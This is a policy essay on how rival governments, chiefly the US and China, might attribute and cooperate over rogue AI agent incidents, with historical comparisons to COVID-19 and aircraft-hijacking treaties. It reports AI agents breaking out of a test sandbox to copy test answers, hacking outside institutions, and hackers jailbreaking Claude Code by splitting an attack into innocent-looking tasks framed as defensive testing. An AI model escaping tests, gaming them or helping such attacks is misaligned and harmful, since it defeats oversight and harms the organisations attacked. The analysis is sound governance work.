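Some commercial products already combine work from several countries. Slashdot reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A customer in India could use such a model to run an agent on a server rented in Germany, which would bring the number of countries involved to four.

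Investigators who recover the weights from a server can compare them with published models. An unaltered copy matches exactly. Light retraining keeps the model's design and vocabulary and changes most of its parameters only slightly, so a statistical comparison still shows that the models are related. Heavy retraining, or merging two models, makes the comparison less certain. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and concluded that Huawei had copied Alibaba's. Huawei denied this. Two governments could have a similar dispute after an incident, with much more at stake.

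Without the weights, investigators have to identify the model from the agent's behaviour alone. If they ask the agent what model it is, it may give the wrong name, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its intruder in July 2026 but could not tell which model produced them.

### The case for blaming China

An accuser would first argue that China had plenty of warning. On 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, British and American government testers released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, Kimi completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The assessment also gave Moonshot some grounds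 for publishing the weights. Kimi averaged 17 steps of the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so 20 times.

The safeguards on other Chinese models look no stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. According to Epoch AI, its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Chinese developers also know that agents can misbehave. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

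The two House committees make the charge against the Chinese state as well as the companies. They say that China's cabinet has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing keep loss-making developers in business. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing can restrict access, an accuser could treat each release it allows as a government decision.

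Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department required a licence in June 2026 for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Moonshot could not switch off its open-weight model Kimi K3, even if President Xi ordered it to.

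### The case against

Encouraging companies to publish software is very different from directing an attack. Under the rules of state responsibility, even heavy state funding does not make a private company's conduct the state's own. The duty of due diligence does not easily apply either, because it concerns harm coming from a state's territory. An agent running on a server in Singapore is not attacking from China, regardless of who trained it. Many foreign users also download the weights from Hugging Face, an American company that could have refused to host them, rather than from China.

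Later users can also change a model in ways its developer never intended. The House committees say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards. By that estimate, even if Moonshot had trained Kimi to refuse every hacking request, a determined criminal could have undone that training at little cost. The committees mean this as a criticism of open release, but it also makes the person who removes the safeguards more responsible for what follows.

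Most people use open-weight models for ordinary work. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) also criticised two American companies, Airbnb and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, for building products on Chinese models. American firms publish open-weight models too, including Amazon's Ergo. A rule that held a country responsible for whatever strangers did with its companies' models would apply to the United States as soon as a rogue agent ran on one of the American models.

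The committees' report also makes it harder for Americans to blame China. The committees allege that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own on them, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. If so, part of a Chinese model's hacking ability came from the United States. An American official could fairly reply that the Chinese companies copied the ability and left out the safeguards, but that complaint is about the companies' conduct and does not show that their government caused an outbreak.

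*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, information and ability to respond. This seems the most workable principle. Under it, the developer bears the main responsibility before release, when it can still test the model or hold it back, and hosts and operators bear it once copies are running.

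### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face investigation

An open-weight Chinese model helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to read the intruder's log because their safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped staff reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen passwords in the log to an outside provider.

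The same lack of restraint that SaferAI criticised made GLM-5.2 useful here. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending itself, and that governments should not judge a model by its country of origin. Axios reported that same week that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complains that the technology debate has been "conducted almost entirely in the language of competition", although the incident raised a different problem, an AI model pursuing its task in a way that nobody wanted.

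Sherman is right about the ban, but the case supports open-weight models in general more than Chinese ones in particular. A defender with a good American open-weight model could have done the same work. Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

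Suspicion could also easily have fallen on China in this case. One of Hugging Face's early guesses was that an unrestricted open-weight model was responsible, and the best of those were Chinese, so a politician could have plausibly accused China before OpenAI came forward.

### Kimi K3's escape from a test

In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the firm was testing the model's defensive skills and had left internet access open by mistake. Kimi used this access to copy the test answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forkast adds that the model did not try to attack any outside system.

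This was cheating on a test, and much less serious than what the American models had done. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) compared the cases and noted that the American models had also hacked outside institutions. But Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, thought Kimi was more worrying in one respect, because anyone could already download it and run it as it was, while the American models were unreleased or had their safeguards deliberately lowered for the tests.

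Singer's point supports blaming Moonshot for weak safeguards, but it is a poor reason to blame China, because an American company had misconfigured a test built on British government software. The reports mention no complaint to Beijing, and there was no victim to make one. If Kimi had gone on to break into a foreign hospital, Frontier would have looked much like OpenAI did in July, as the company that lost control of an agent during a test, though headlines would probably still have mentioned that Moonshot is Chinese.

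### Chinese hackers with an American model

The roles were reversed in a case from 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world and had got into a few of them. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. These were not rogue agents, since people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

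Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. No government is publicly known to have blamed the United States for the attacks, even though an American model carried out most of the work. Anthropic faced questions about its safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked its chief executive to testify, but those accused of the attacks were the users and the state thought to be behind them.

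American politicians have treated Chinese models differently. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and they call the breaches an early warning about Chinese AI. They had also focused on China in the Claude case, but because of who was using the model rather than who had made it.

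One reasonable defence of this difference is that Anthropic could cut off its attackers and DeepSeek could not. But China could answer that in 2017 the White House put none of the blame for WannaCry on the NSA, which had lost the exploit that the attackers used. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, already argues that American politicians find it easier to cast China as malign than to face it as a competitor.

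### The precedent of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows what can happen when governments blame a country for something that spreads by itself. By mid-March 2020, less than three months after China reported the first cases, President Trump was calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The virus was still spreading, and neither side had good evidence.

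Even asking for an investigation had consequences. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry. The next month China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because Australian farmers were selling it too cheaply. China later restricted other Australian goods, such as wine, and kept the barley duties until August 2023.

Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and several Chinese institutions in April 2020. American law protects foreign states from most lawsuits, and in 2024 an appeals court threw out nearly all the claims, including those about letting COVID-19 spread. It allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because that was commercial activity. China never defended the case, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. The court did not decide that China caused the pandemic,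 though people often describe the judgment that way. In December 2025 Missouri announced that Wuhan's city government and two Chinese scientific institutions had sued the state in return, for about $50 billion.

The effect on the evidence was worse than the lawsuits. World Health Organization (WHO) experts reached Wuhan in January 2021 and had trouble getting raw data. That July, China rejected a plan for further research into the origin of COVID-19 that included audits of its laboratories. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the city's laboratories.

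Some of this secrecy began before foreign governments had accused anyone. On 3 January 2020, China's health commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the new disease without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. The accusations probably made the secrecy worse by giving officials a patriotic reason to withhold data that foreign lawyers might use. By the summer of 2020, a Chinese official who wanted to share more would have had a hard time arguing for it.

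Investigators of an AI outbreak would have one large advantage over the scientists who studied the virus, because anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking China. The developer would still hold information that others needed, such as its safety tests, the weaknesses it had found and any records of who downloaded the model early. This could help defenders recognise the agents or lure them into a trap. If foreign politicians were already demanding damages, Moonshot's lawyers would advise it to say nothing, and the Chinese government might forbid it to speak.

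### Restrictions on foreign models

By mid-October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from general use (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In July, ChinaTechNews reported that officials were considering milder steps, such as procurement limits and security warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). Congress had more specific proposals.

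| American measure | What it restricts | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of American technology to listed companies, including Z.ai | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies' use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department's use of models from at least ten Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | Proposed |

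The Entity List did not stop Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Australia, Taiwan and other governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025, largely because they feared it would send data to China. Running the model's weights on a private server does not send data there.

These measures would do little against an outbreak, because they protect government offices from relying on Chinese software and a rogue agent needs only one willing or careless host anywhere. The Senate's rule on derived models might still help investigators, because it would require suppliers to find out and record which base model their products use.

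### Developer, host or state?

If investigators recovered a Chinese model's weights from the first infected servers, the developer's name would probably be public within days. Journalists and legislators abroad would then talk about Chinese AI, regardless of who had released the agents. A formal accusation by a government is less likely at that stage, because the accuser would need to explain why publishing the model was a wrongful act by China. In 2026, governments blamed OpenAI rather than the US government.

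Companies are more likely than countries to face legal consequences. A developer like Moonshot lacks the immunity that protected China from most of Missouri's claims, but a hospital suing it would have to prove that the published model caused the harm, rather than someone's later changes to it. The hosting company would be easier to hold liable because it can still switch the machines off and has no excuse for leaving them running after a warning.

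Blame would move to the Chinese state if it ignored specific warnings about agents on Chinese servers, ordered Moonshot not to help, or was suspected of a deliberate release. China's rivals would be quicker than other countries to see signs of any of these. If Moonshot published a tool for detecting the agents and answered foreign investigators' questions in the first week, even a hostile government would find it awkward to accuse China of sheltering them.

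## Why did Cold War rivals cooperate against aircraft hijacking?

Hostile governments have cooperated before against offenders, even when each suspected the other of sending them. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers tried to seize about 300 airliners worldwide. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, which had had no diplomatic relations with the United States since 1961. By spring 1973, the two countries had agreed to punish or return hijackers, and the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the same two treaties against attacks on aircraft. This cooperation took more than a decade to achieve, and the agreements may not have been the main reason hijackings fell.

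### From escape route to crime

The first wave of hijackings began in 1947 and carried people out of communist Eastern Europe. Western governments gave the hijackers asylum. When Czechoslovakia asked for one of them back, the United States replied that no law required it to return people who had fled for political reasons. It treated Cuban hijackers the same way after Fidel Castro took power in 1959. Hijackers took twelve planes out of Cuba in about two years, and the Americans gave asylum even to a group of nine who had killed a guard on board.

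On 1 May 1961 a passenger became the first to force an American airliner to fly to Cuba. Three more attempts followed that summer, and Cuba proposed that the two countries return each other's hijackers. The Kennedy administration refused, probably because it did not want to send back Cubans it regarded as refugees. It agreed only to exchange stolen planes and boats.

Each side suspected the other of a plot. One congressman called for a naval and air blockade of Cuba until Castro guaranteed that the hijackings would stop. At a secret meeting in Uruguay in August, the Cuban minister Che Guevara told an adviser to Kennedy that Cuba had not organised any of the hijackings and suspected a CIA agent of carrying out the latest one.

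The numbers then stayed low until 1968. In the table, the figures for American aircraft come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) and include small private planes. Those for foreign airlines come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), which starts in 1970. Both sources include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

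| Year | American aircraft | Foreign airlines | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5 | – | The US makes hijacking a federal crime |
| 1962 | 1 | – | |
| 1963 | 0 | – | States sign the Tokyo Convention |
| 1964 | 1 | – | |
| 1965 | 4 | – | |
| 1966 | 0 | – | |
| 1967 | 1 | – | |
| 1968 | 22 | – | |
| 1969 | 40 | – | Cuba passes a hijacking law; Tokyo takes effect |
| 1970 | 27 | 49 | States sign the Hague Convention |
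| 1971 | 27 | 30 | States sign the Montreal Convention; The Hague takes effect |
| 1972 | 31 | 30 | |
| 1973 | 2 | 20 | The US screens all passengers; Montreal takes effect; the US and Cuba reach an agreement |
| 1974 | 7 | 17 | |

By 1969 American airlines were the main victims of hijacking, and the United States wanted the kind of agreement with Cuba that it had turned down eight years earlier. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, admitted to President Nixon that the United States was now offering Cuba essentially what Cuba had once proposed.

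### What each treaty added

The Tokyo Convention of 1963 dealt with crimes on aircraft in general. It confirmed that the country where an aircraft is registered can apply its criminal law on board, even over the open sea. If someone seizes a plane, the country where it lands must help return control to the captain, let the passengers and crew continue their journey, and give back the aircraft. An early American draft would also have required countries to extradite hijackers, but the final text left that out, so a government could return the plane and let the hijacker go free.

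Even this modest treaty took six years to come into force. CAAT's *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (2019), the Thai aviation authority's list of the treaty's members, shows that the United States did not ratify it until September 1969, in the worst year of hijackings for American airlines.

The Hague Convention of 1970 closed the main gap. It covers anyone on board an aircraft in flight who by force, threats or intimidation "seizes, or exercises control of, that aircraft", in the wording published by Likumi.lv, Latvia's legal database. Members must make this a crime with severe penalties. A member that finds a hijacker on its territory must either extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". Under this duty, known as "extradite or prosecute", hijackers have no safe haven in any member state, but no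 member has to hand a person over to an enemy.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, asked for a study of hijacking in September 1968. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, representatives of 13 states wrote a first draft of the treaty in 1969, and it came into force on 14 October 1971. That was quick for a treaty, but in the meantime hijackers made nearly a hundred attempts on American airliners alone.

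The Montreal Convention of 1971 applied the same duty to sabotage, such as putting a bomb on an aircraft or damaging navigation equipment. Bombs had exploded on a Swiss and an Austrian airliner on the same day in February 1970, and the Swiss plane crashed, killing 47 people.

| | In force | United States joined | Soviet Union joined | China joined | Cuba joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1963 | December 1969 | 1969 | 1988 | 1978 | 2001 |
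| The Hague, 1970 | October 1971 | 1971 | 1971 | 1980 | 2001 |
| Montreal, 1971 | January 1973 | 1972 | 1973 | 1980 | 2001 |

Cuba, the destination of most American hijackers until 1971, did not join any of the three treaties until decades after the wave had ended. Its president said that ratifying a convention would not stop hijackings, which he blamed on racism in America and the war in Vietnam.

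### Why Moscow changed its position

American diplomats had been trying since 1968 to stop countries from giving hijackers asylum. Denmark and Britain resisted, as did South American countries with a tradition of sheltering dissidents. Opinion shifted in September 1970, when the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked several airliners, including British, Swiss and American planes, and took most of them to Jordan.

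The Soviet Union had taken little part in this work. It did not join ICAO until November 1970, and hijackers had rarely escaped the country in a Soviet aircraft. But on 15 October 1970 a Lithuanian, Pranas Brazinskas, and his teenage son seized an Aeroflot plane near the Black Sea port of Batumi, killed the flight attendant Nadezhda Kurchenko, and forced the pilots to land in Turkey. Twelve days later, two students diverted a small plane to Turkey too. Turkey returned the aircraft but refused to send back the Brazinskases.

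The Hague conference opened less than seven weeks after the killing, and the Soviet delegates wanted hijackers sent back. Washington had spent two decades defending people who hijacked planes to escape communism, so its position had changed more than Moscow's. The two governments did not need to agree on who counted as a refugee, because a country that refused to extradite a hijacker could try the case itself. The United Nations' *Convention for the suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft* (1973) records that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States registered the treaty jointly.

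### The agreement with Cuba

Cuba wanted an agreement between equals rather than a treaty shaped by Washington. On 16 September 1969, it passed a law that allowed it to return hijackers to countries willing to do the same, while keeping the right to grant asylum. In December, it told the Americans it was "disposed to work out an agreement", according to Kissinger's report to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The talks then stalled because the State Department still expected to give asylum to most hijackers who arrived from Cuba.

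A violent hijacking restarted talks between the United States and Cuba. On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways flight, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear facility in Tennessee. They shot the co-pilot and eventually landed in Havana, where the Cubans arrested them. Within days Cuban state radio said the government was ready for a broad agreement. Castro's government was also trying to repair its relations with the rest of Latin America, and sheltering violent criminals made that harder.

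The United States and Cuba exchanged notes on 15 February 1973, with Switzerland representing the Americans in Havana and Czechoslovakia representing the Cubans in Washington. Their agreement, published in the United Nations' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974), covers boats as well as planes. The country a hijacker reaches must return the hijacker or try them for the offence with the heaviest penalty. It must also send back the passengers, the craft and any ransom. Each side promised to punish anyone who used its territory to organise attacks on the other, which mattered to Cuba because armed exile groups were based in Florida.

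Either country could show leniency to a hijacker who faced a real and imminent danger of death for political reasons and had no other way out, but only if the hijacker had hurt nobody and demanded no money. By agreeing to this, the United States gave up much of the principle on which it had refused Cuba's offer in 1961.

Nixon insisted that the agreement should not lead to normal relations, and the American embargo stayed in place. This probably made the agreement easier to sign, because neither government had to defend a wider reconciliation at home.

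The agreement ended after the next serious accusation. On 6 October 1976 a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner off Barbados and killed all 73 people on board. Castro blamed the CIA and announced nine days later that Cuba would end the agreement, which the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* called "unjustified and arbitrary". The two countries still cooperated in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) describes Cuban officials taking hijackers into custody in 1982. American and Cuban officials were still discussing hijacking in 2023, according to OnCubaNews' *Cuba and U.S. exchange information to cooperate against terrorism* (2023).

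### Political hijackers and countries that sheltered them

The Hague Convention left in place the old rule that a state may refuse to extradite someone for a political offence, but a state that refuses must submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide as they would for any other serious crime. The prosecutors may drop the case, and a court may be lenient. In 1978 an East German, Hans Tiede, used a toy gun to divert a Polish airliner to West Berlin. A jury in an American court there acquitted him of hijacking and convicted him only of taking a hostage, and he was released after about nine months in custody. The Brazinskases served a few years in Turkey and later settled in the United States, which never sent them to the Soviet Union.

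The treaties also gave members no way to punish a government that sheltered hijackers. The United States and Canada wanted states to be able to jointly cut off air services to such a country. Governments met in Rome in August and September 1973 to consider this and several milder proposals, and adopted none of them. The Soviet Union and France argued that only the UN Security Council could impose such sanctions. Israel had also made agreement harder a few weeks before the meeting, when its fighter jets forced down a Lebanese airliner in search of a Palestinian leader. Many delegates were more interested in condemning the interception than in punishing states that sheltered hijackers.

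In 1978 the leaders of seven rich democracies declared in Bonn that they would stop flights to any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. After Afghanistan's government helped the hijackers of a Pakistani airliner in 1981, the seven invoked the declaration, and Britain, France and West Germany ended their air links with the country. The seven could act without Soviet consent because they controlled much of the world's air travel.

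### What made hijackings fall?

Hijackings of American aircraft fell from 31 in 1972 to two in 1973. On 5 January 1973 the government began requiring airlines to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) recounts that the airlines had used their political influence for years to block measures that might annoy their customers. The agreement with Cuba came six weeks after the searches began, so the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed to the decline.

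In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes used data up to the end of 1972 to estimate how many more hijackings there would have been by late 1976 without screening and with hijackers no more likely to be caught than in 1972. He estimated 41 to 67, in addition to the 11 that took place. He attributed about 55% of the reduction to people who did not try because they expected the search to catch them, and the rest to the greater risk of arrest once a hijacking had begun.

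The agreement with Cuba can account for only part of the remaining 45%. In 1969, 96% of hijackers of American airliners wanted to go to Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% did. If that proportion had continued, the agreement would account for at most a quarter of the 45%, or about a tenth of all the hijackings prevented.

Cuba had begun to lose its appeal to hijackers well before the agreement. Landes links this to news of how Cuba treated them, some of it from people who had come home voluntarily. But the total number of hijackings still rose from 27 in 1970 to 31 in 1972, because other hijackers began demanding ransoms and parachutes.

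In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They estimated how each measure affected the rate of new attempts, allowing for the hijackers' motives and the success of recent hijackings. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Measure | Flights from the US | Flights from elsewhere | Flights diverted to Cuba | Terrorist hijackings |
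|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba's law against hijacking | Down 39% | No clear effect | Down 34% | No clear effect |
| Tighter American screening, January 1972 | No fall | Down 40% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Metal detectors, airport police and the US-Cuba agreement, early 1973 | Down 80% | Down 48% | Down 62% | No clear effect |

The last row combines three measures because they began within about a month of each other and the researchers could not separate their effects. The estimate in the first row may partly reflect something else that discouraged hijackers, because the researchers date Cuba's law to October 1970, a year after Cuba passed it.

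Landes estimated that catching more hijackers would have reduced American hijackings more than a decline in the fashion for hijacking, which some people thought would have faded anyway. Using foreign hijackings as a measure of the fashion, Landes found that halving foreign hijackings between 1968 and 1972 would have cut American ones by 15 to 19%, whereas catching 80% of hijackers instead of 45% would have cut them by 55 to 63%. Imitation did matter, though. Dugan and colleagues cite a study by Robert Holden, which found that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for ransom led to two. Failed attempts had no such effect, so stopping one hijacker at the gate probably prevented others from trying.

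A later wave of hijackings suggests that refuge still mattered when screening failed. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counts 21 hijackings of American airliners in 1980, the most since 1972. Many of the hijackers were recent Cuban refugees who wanted to go home and carried bottles of petrol, which metal detectors could not find. In September Cuba sent two of them back to the United States for trial, and the wave stopped almost at once. Hijackings fell to seven in 1981 but rose to 17 in 1983, so returning two hijackers did not end the problem permanently.

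Neither study measures the effect of the Hague or Montreal conventions separately. Hijackings of foreign airlines fell from 49 in 1970 to 30 in 1971, but the Hague Convention took effect only late in 1971, and the number was back up to 39 in 1990, when most countries had joined. Screening was probably the main reason the American wave ended, and Cuba's change of policy was the second. The treaties may have kept hijackers from finding new refuges, but that effect would be hard to detect in the figures.

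### Would the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Cooperation depended most on both sides becoming victims. The United States saw little need to punish hijackers while most of them were leaving Cuba, and the Soviet Union began to act against hijacking after its own aircraft were hijacked to Turkey. An outbreak of rogue AI agents would probably harm many countries within weeks, which should make governments' interests converge sooner. But the damage could be uneven, and a country whose rivals were suffering most might wait, as the United States did in 1961. If the agents doubled in number every week, that country would have far less time to reconsider than the twelve years the United States took.

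Hijacking also involved a person whom police could arrest as soon as the plane landed. The duty to extradite or prosecute depends on having such a person, so it would fail in an outbreak with nobody to arrest, just as the cybercrime treaties struggle without a culprit. Governments could instead accept a similar duty for machines. A government that learned of a rogue agent on a server in its territory would have to either shut the agent down and preserve the evidence, or let another country's experts help do so. Like the Hague rule, this would give a suspicious government a choice without letting it do nothing. But it would be harder to enforce, because a copy of an agent may run unnoticed for months, while everyone can see where a hijacked airliner has landed.

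The duty in the US-Cuba agreement was narrow enough that the two governments could keep opposing each other over almost everything else. Rivals could make an AI agreement similarly narrow by requiring only that each side act on warnings about particular servers. They would have more trouble if they also had to share model weights or test logs, which, unlike an ordinary airliner, may contain commercial and military secrets.

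Setting blame aside would be the hardest condition to meet. By about 1970, a committee of the US House of Representatives had found no evidence that Cuba had promoted the hijackings, and many hijackers had explained their motives to the crew or the police. An agent's logs might provide similar reassurance, but only if investigators could find and trust them. The Hague Convention helped by requiring a state to deal with the hijacker whether or not anyone suspected a government of sending him. Even so, after more than three years of cooperation, Cuba ended its agreement with the United States over a bombing that it blamed on the CIA.

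Airport screening was probably the measure that helped most against hijacking, and it did not need a foreign government's consent, so the case is also less encouraging about diplomacy than it first appears. The equivalent for AI agents would be better security on the computers they try to enter and stricter identity checks by the companies that rent out servers. Landes put the cost of airport screening at $3 million to $9 million for each hijacking it prevented, so governments should not expect such protection to be cheap. It would also have to cover far more places, because an agent can start from any poorly protected computer in the world, while the United States could search everyone boarding at its own airports.

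## Can rival states warn each other of an AI incident?

Cuba and the United States managed to cooperate over hijackers because each promised the other something narrow, and a promise to send a warning is even narrower. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. Neither government has said publicly who will answer it or what they must report. Older channels between rivals suggest that these details decide whether anyone uses the line and whether the other side believes the warnings.

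### The September agreement

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China in September 2026, four months after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was willing to discuss the subject that weekend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. It covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

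Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the summaries' passages on AI side by side, which differ slightly.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
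| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text never uses it. The difference is probably a matter of taste, and the two governments may mean the same thing, but it could later give officials an excuse not to report some agents. The agents that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread across cheap household devices would run on small models, and an official could argue that nobody would call such a model superintelligent.

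The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the channel and the talks in the same short item. It separately reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent got into a military network, officials might therefore have two channels to choose from, and would need to know which one the other side was monitoring.

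### What November added

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither testing methods nor human authority over important decisions, which Bessent had also named as a subject.

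Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account had Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism. While in Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

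The next day Bessent described a different result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His wording moved between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. The agreement would extend a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns what governments order their own systems to do, so it would not help with an agent that acted without orders.

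Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but has no passage on AI. Russia is not part of the AI channel either.

By early December, neither government had announced that the promised channel was working. The talks had continued despite tensions between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

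### Three blanks

Nobody has said who would staff the channel. Bessent, who negotiated it, runs a finance ministry, but the people who could act quickly on a warning work in computer emergency teams, intelligence agencies and AI companies. Whoever answered would have to pass the message on to them. This can be slow even when relations are friendly, as when OpenAI's email to Services Australia took over a week to reach the right officials.

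It is also unclear what the two governments must report. Bessent spoke of either government notifying the other of a serious incident involving "its" models, which works for a laboratory accident like the one at OpenAI but badly for open-weight models. If a criminal in Brazil retrains a Chinese model and the resulting agents spread from servers in Ohio, the model is Chinese but runs on American machines, so each government could reasonably wait for the other to report the incident. It would be safer to require whichever government finds out first to warn the other.

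The last unsettled question is what the receiver of a warning should do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical event could therefore still look like an attack. At a minimum, the receiver would need to confirm that it had the message, pass it to the people defending its networks, and say when it would reply.

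### Why tell a rival, and why not

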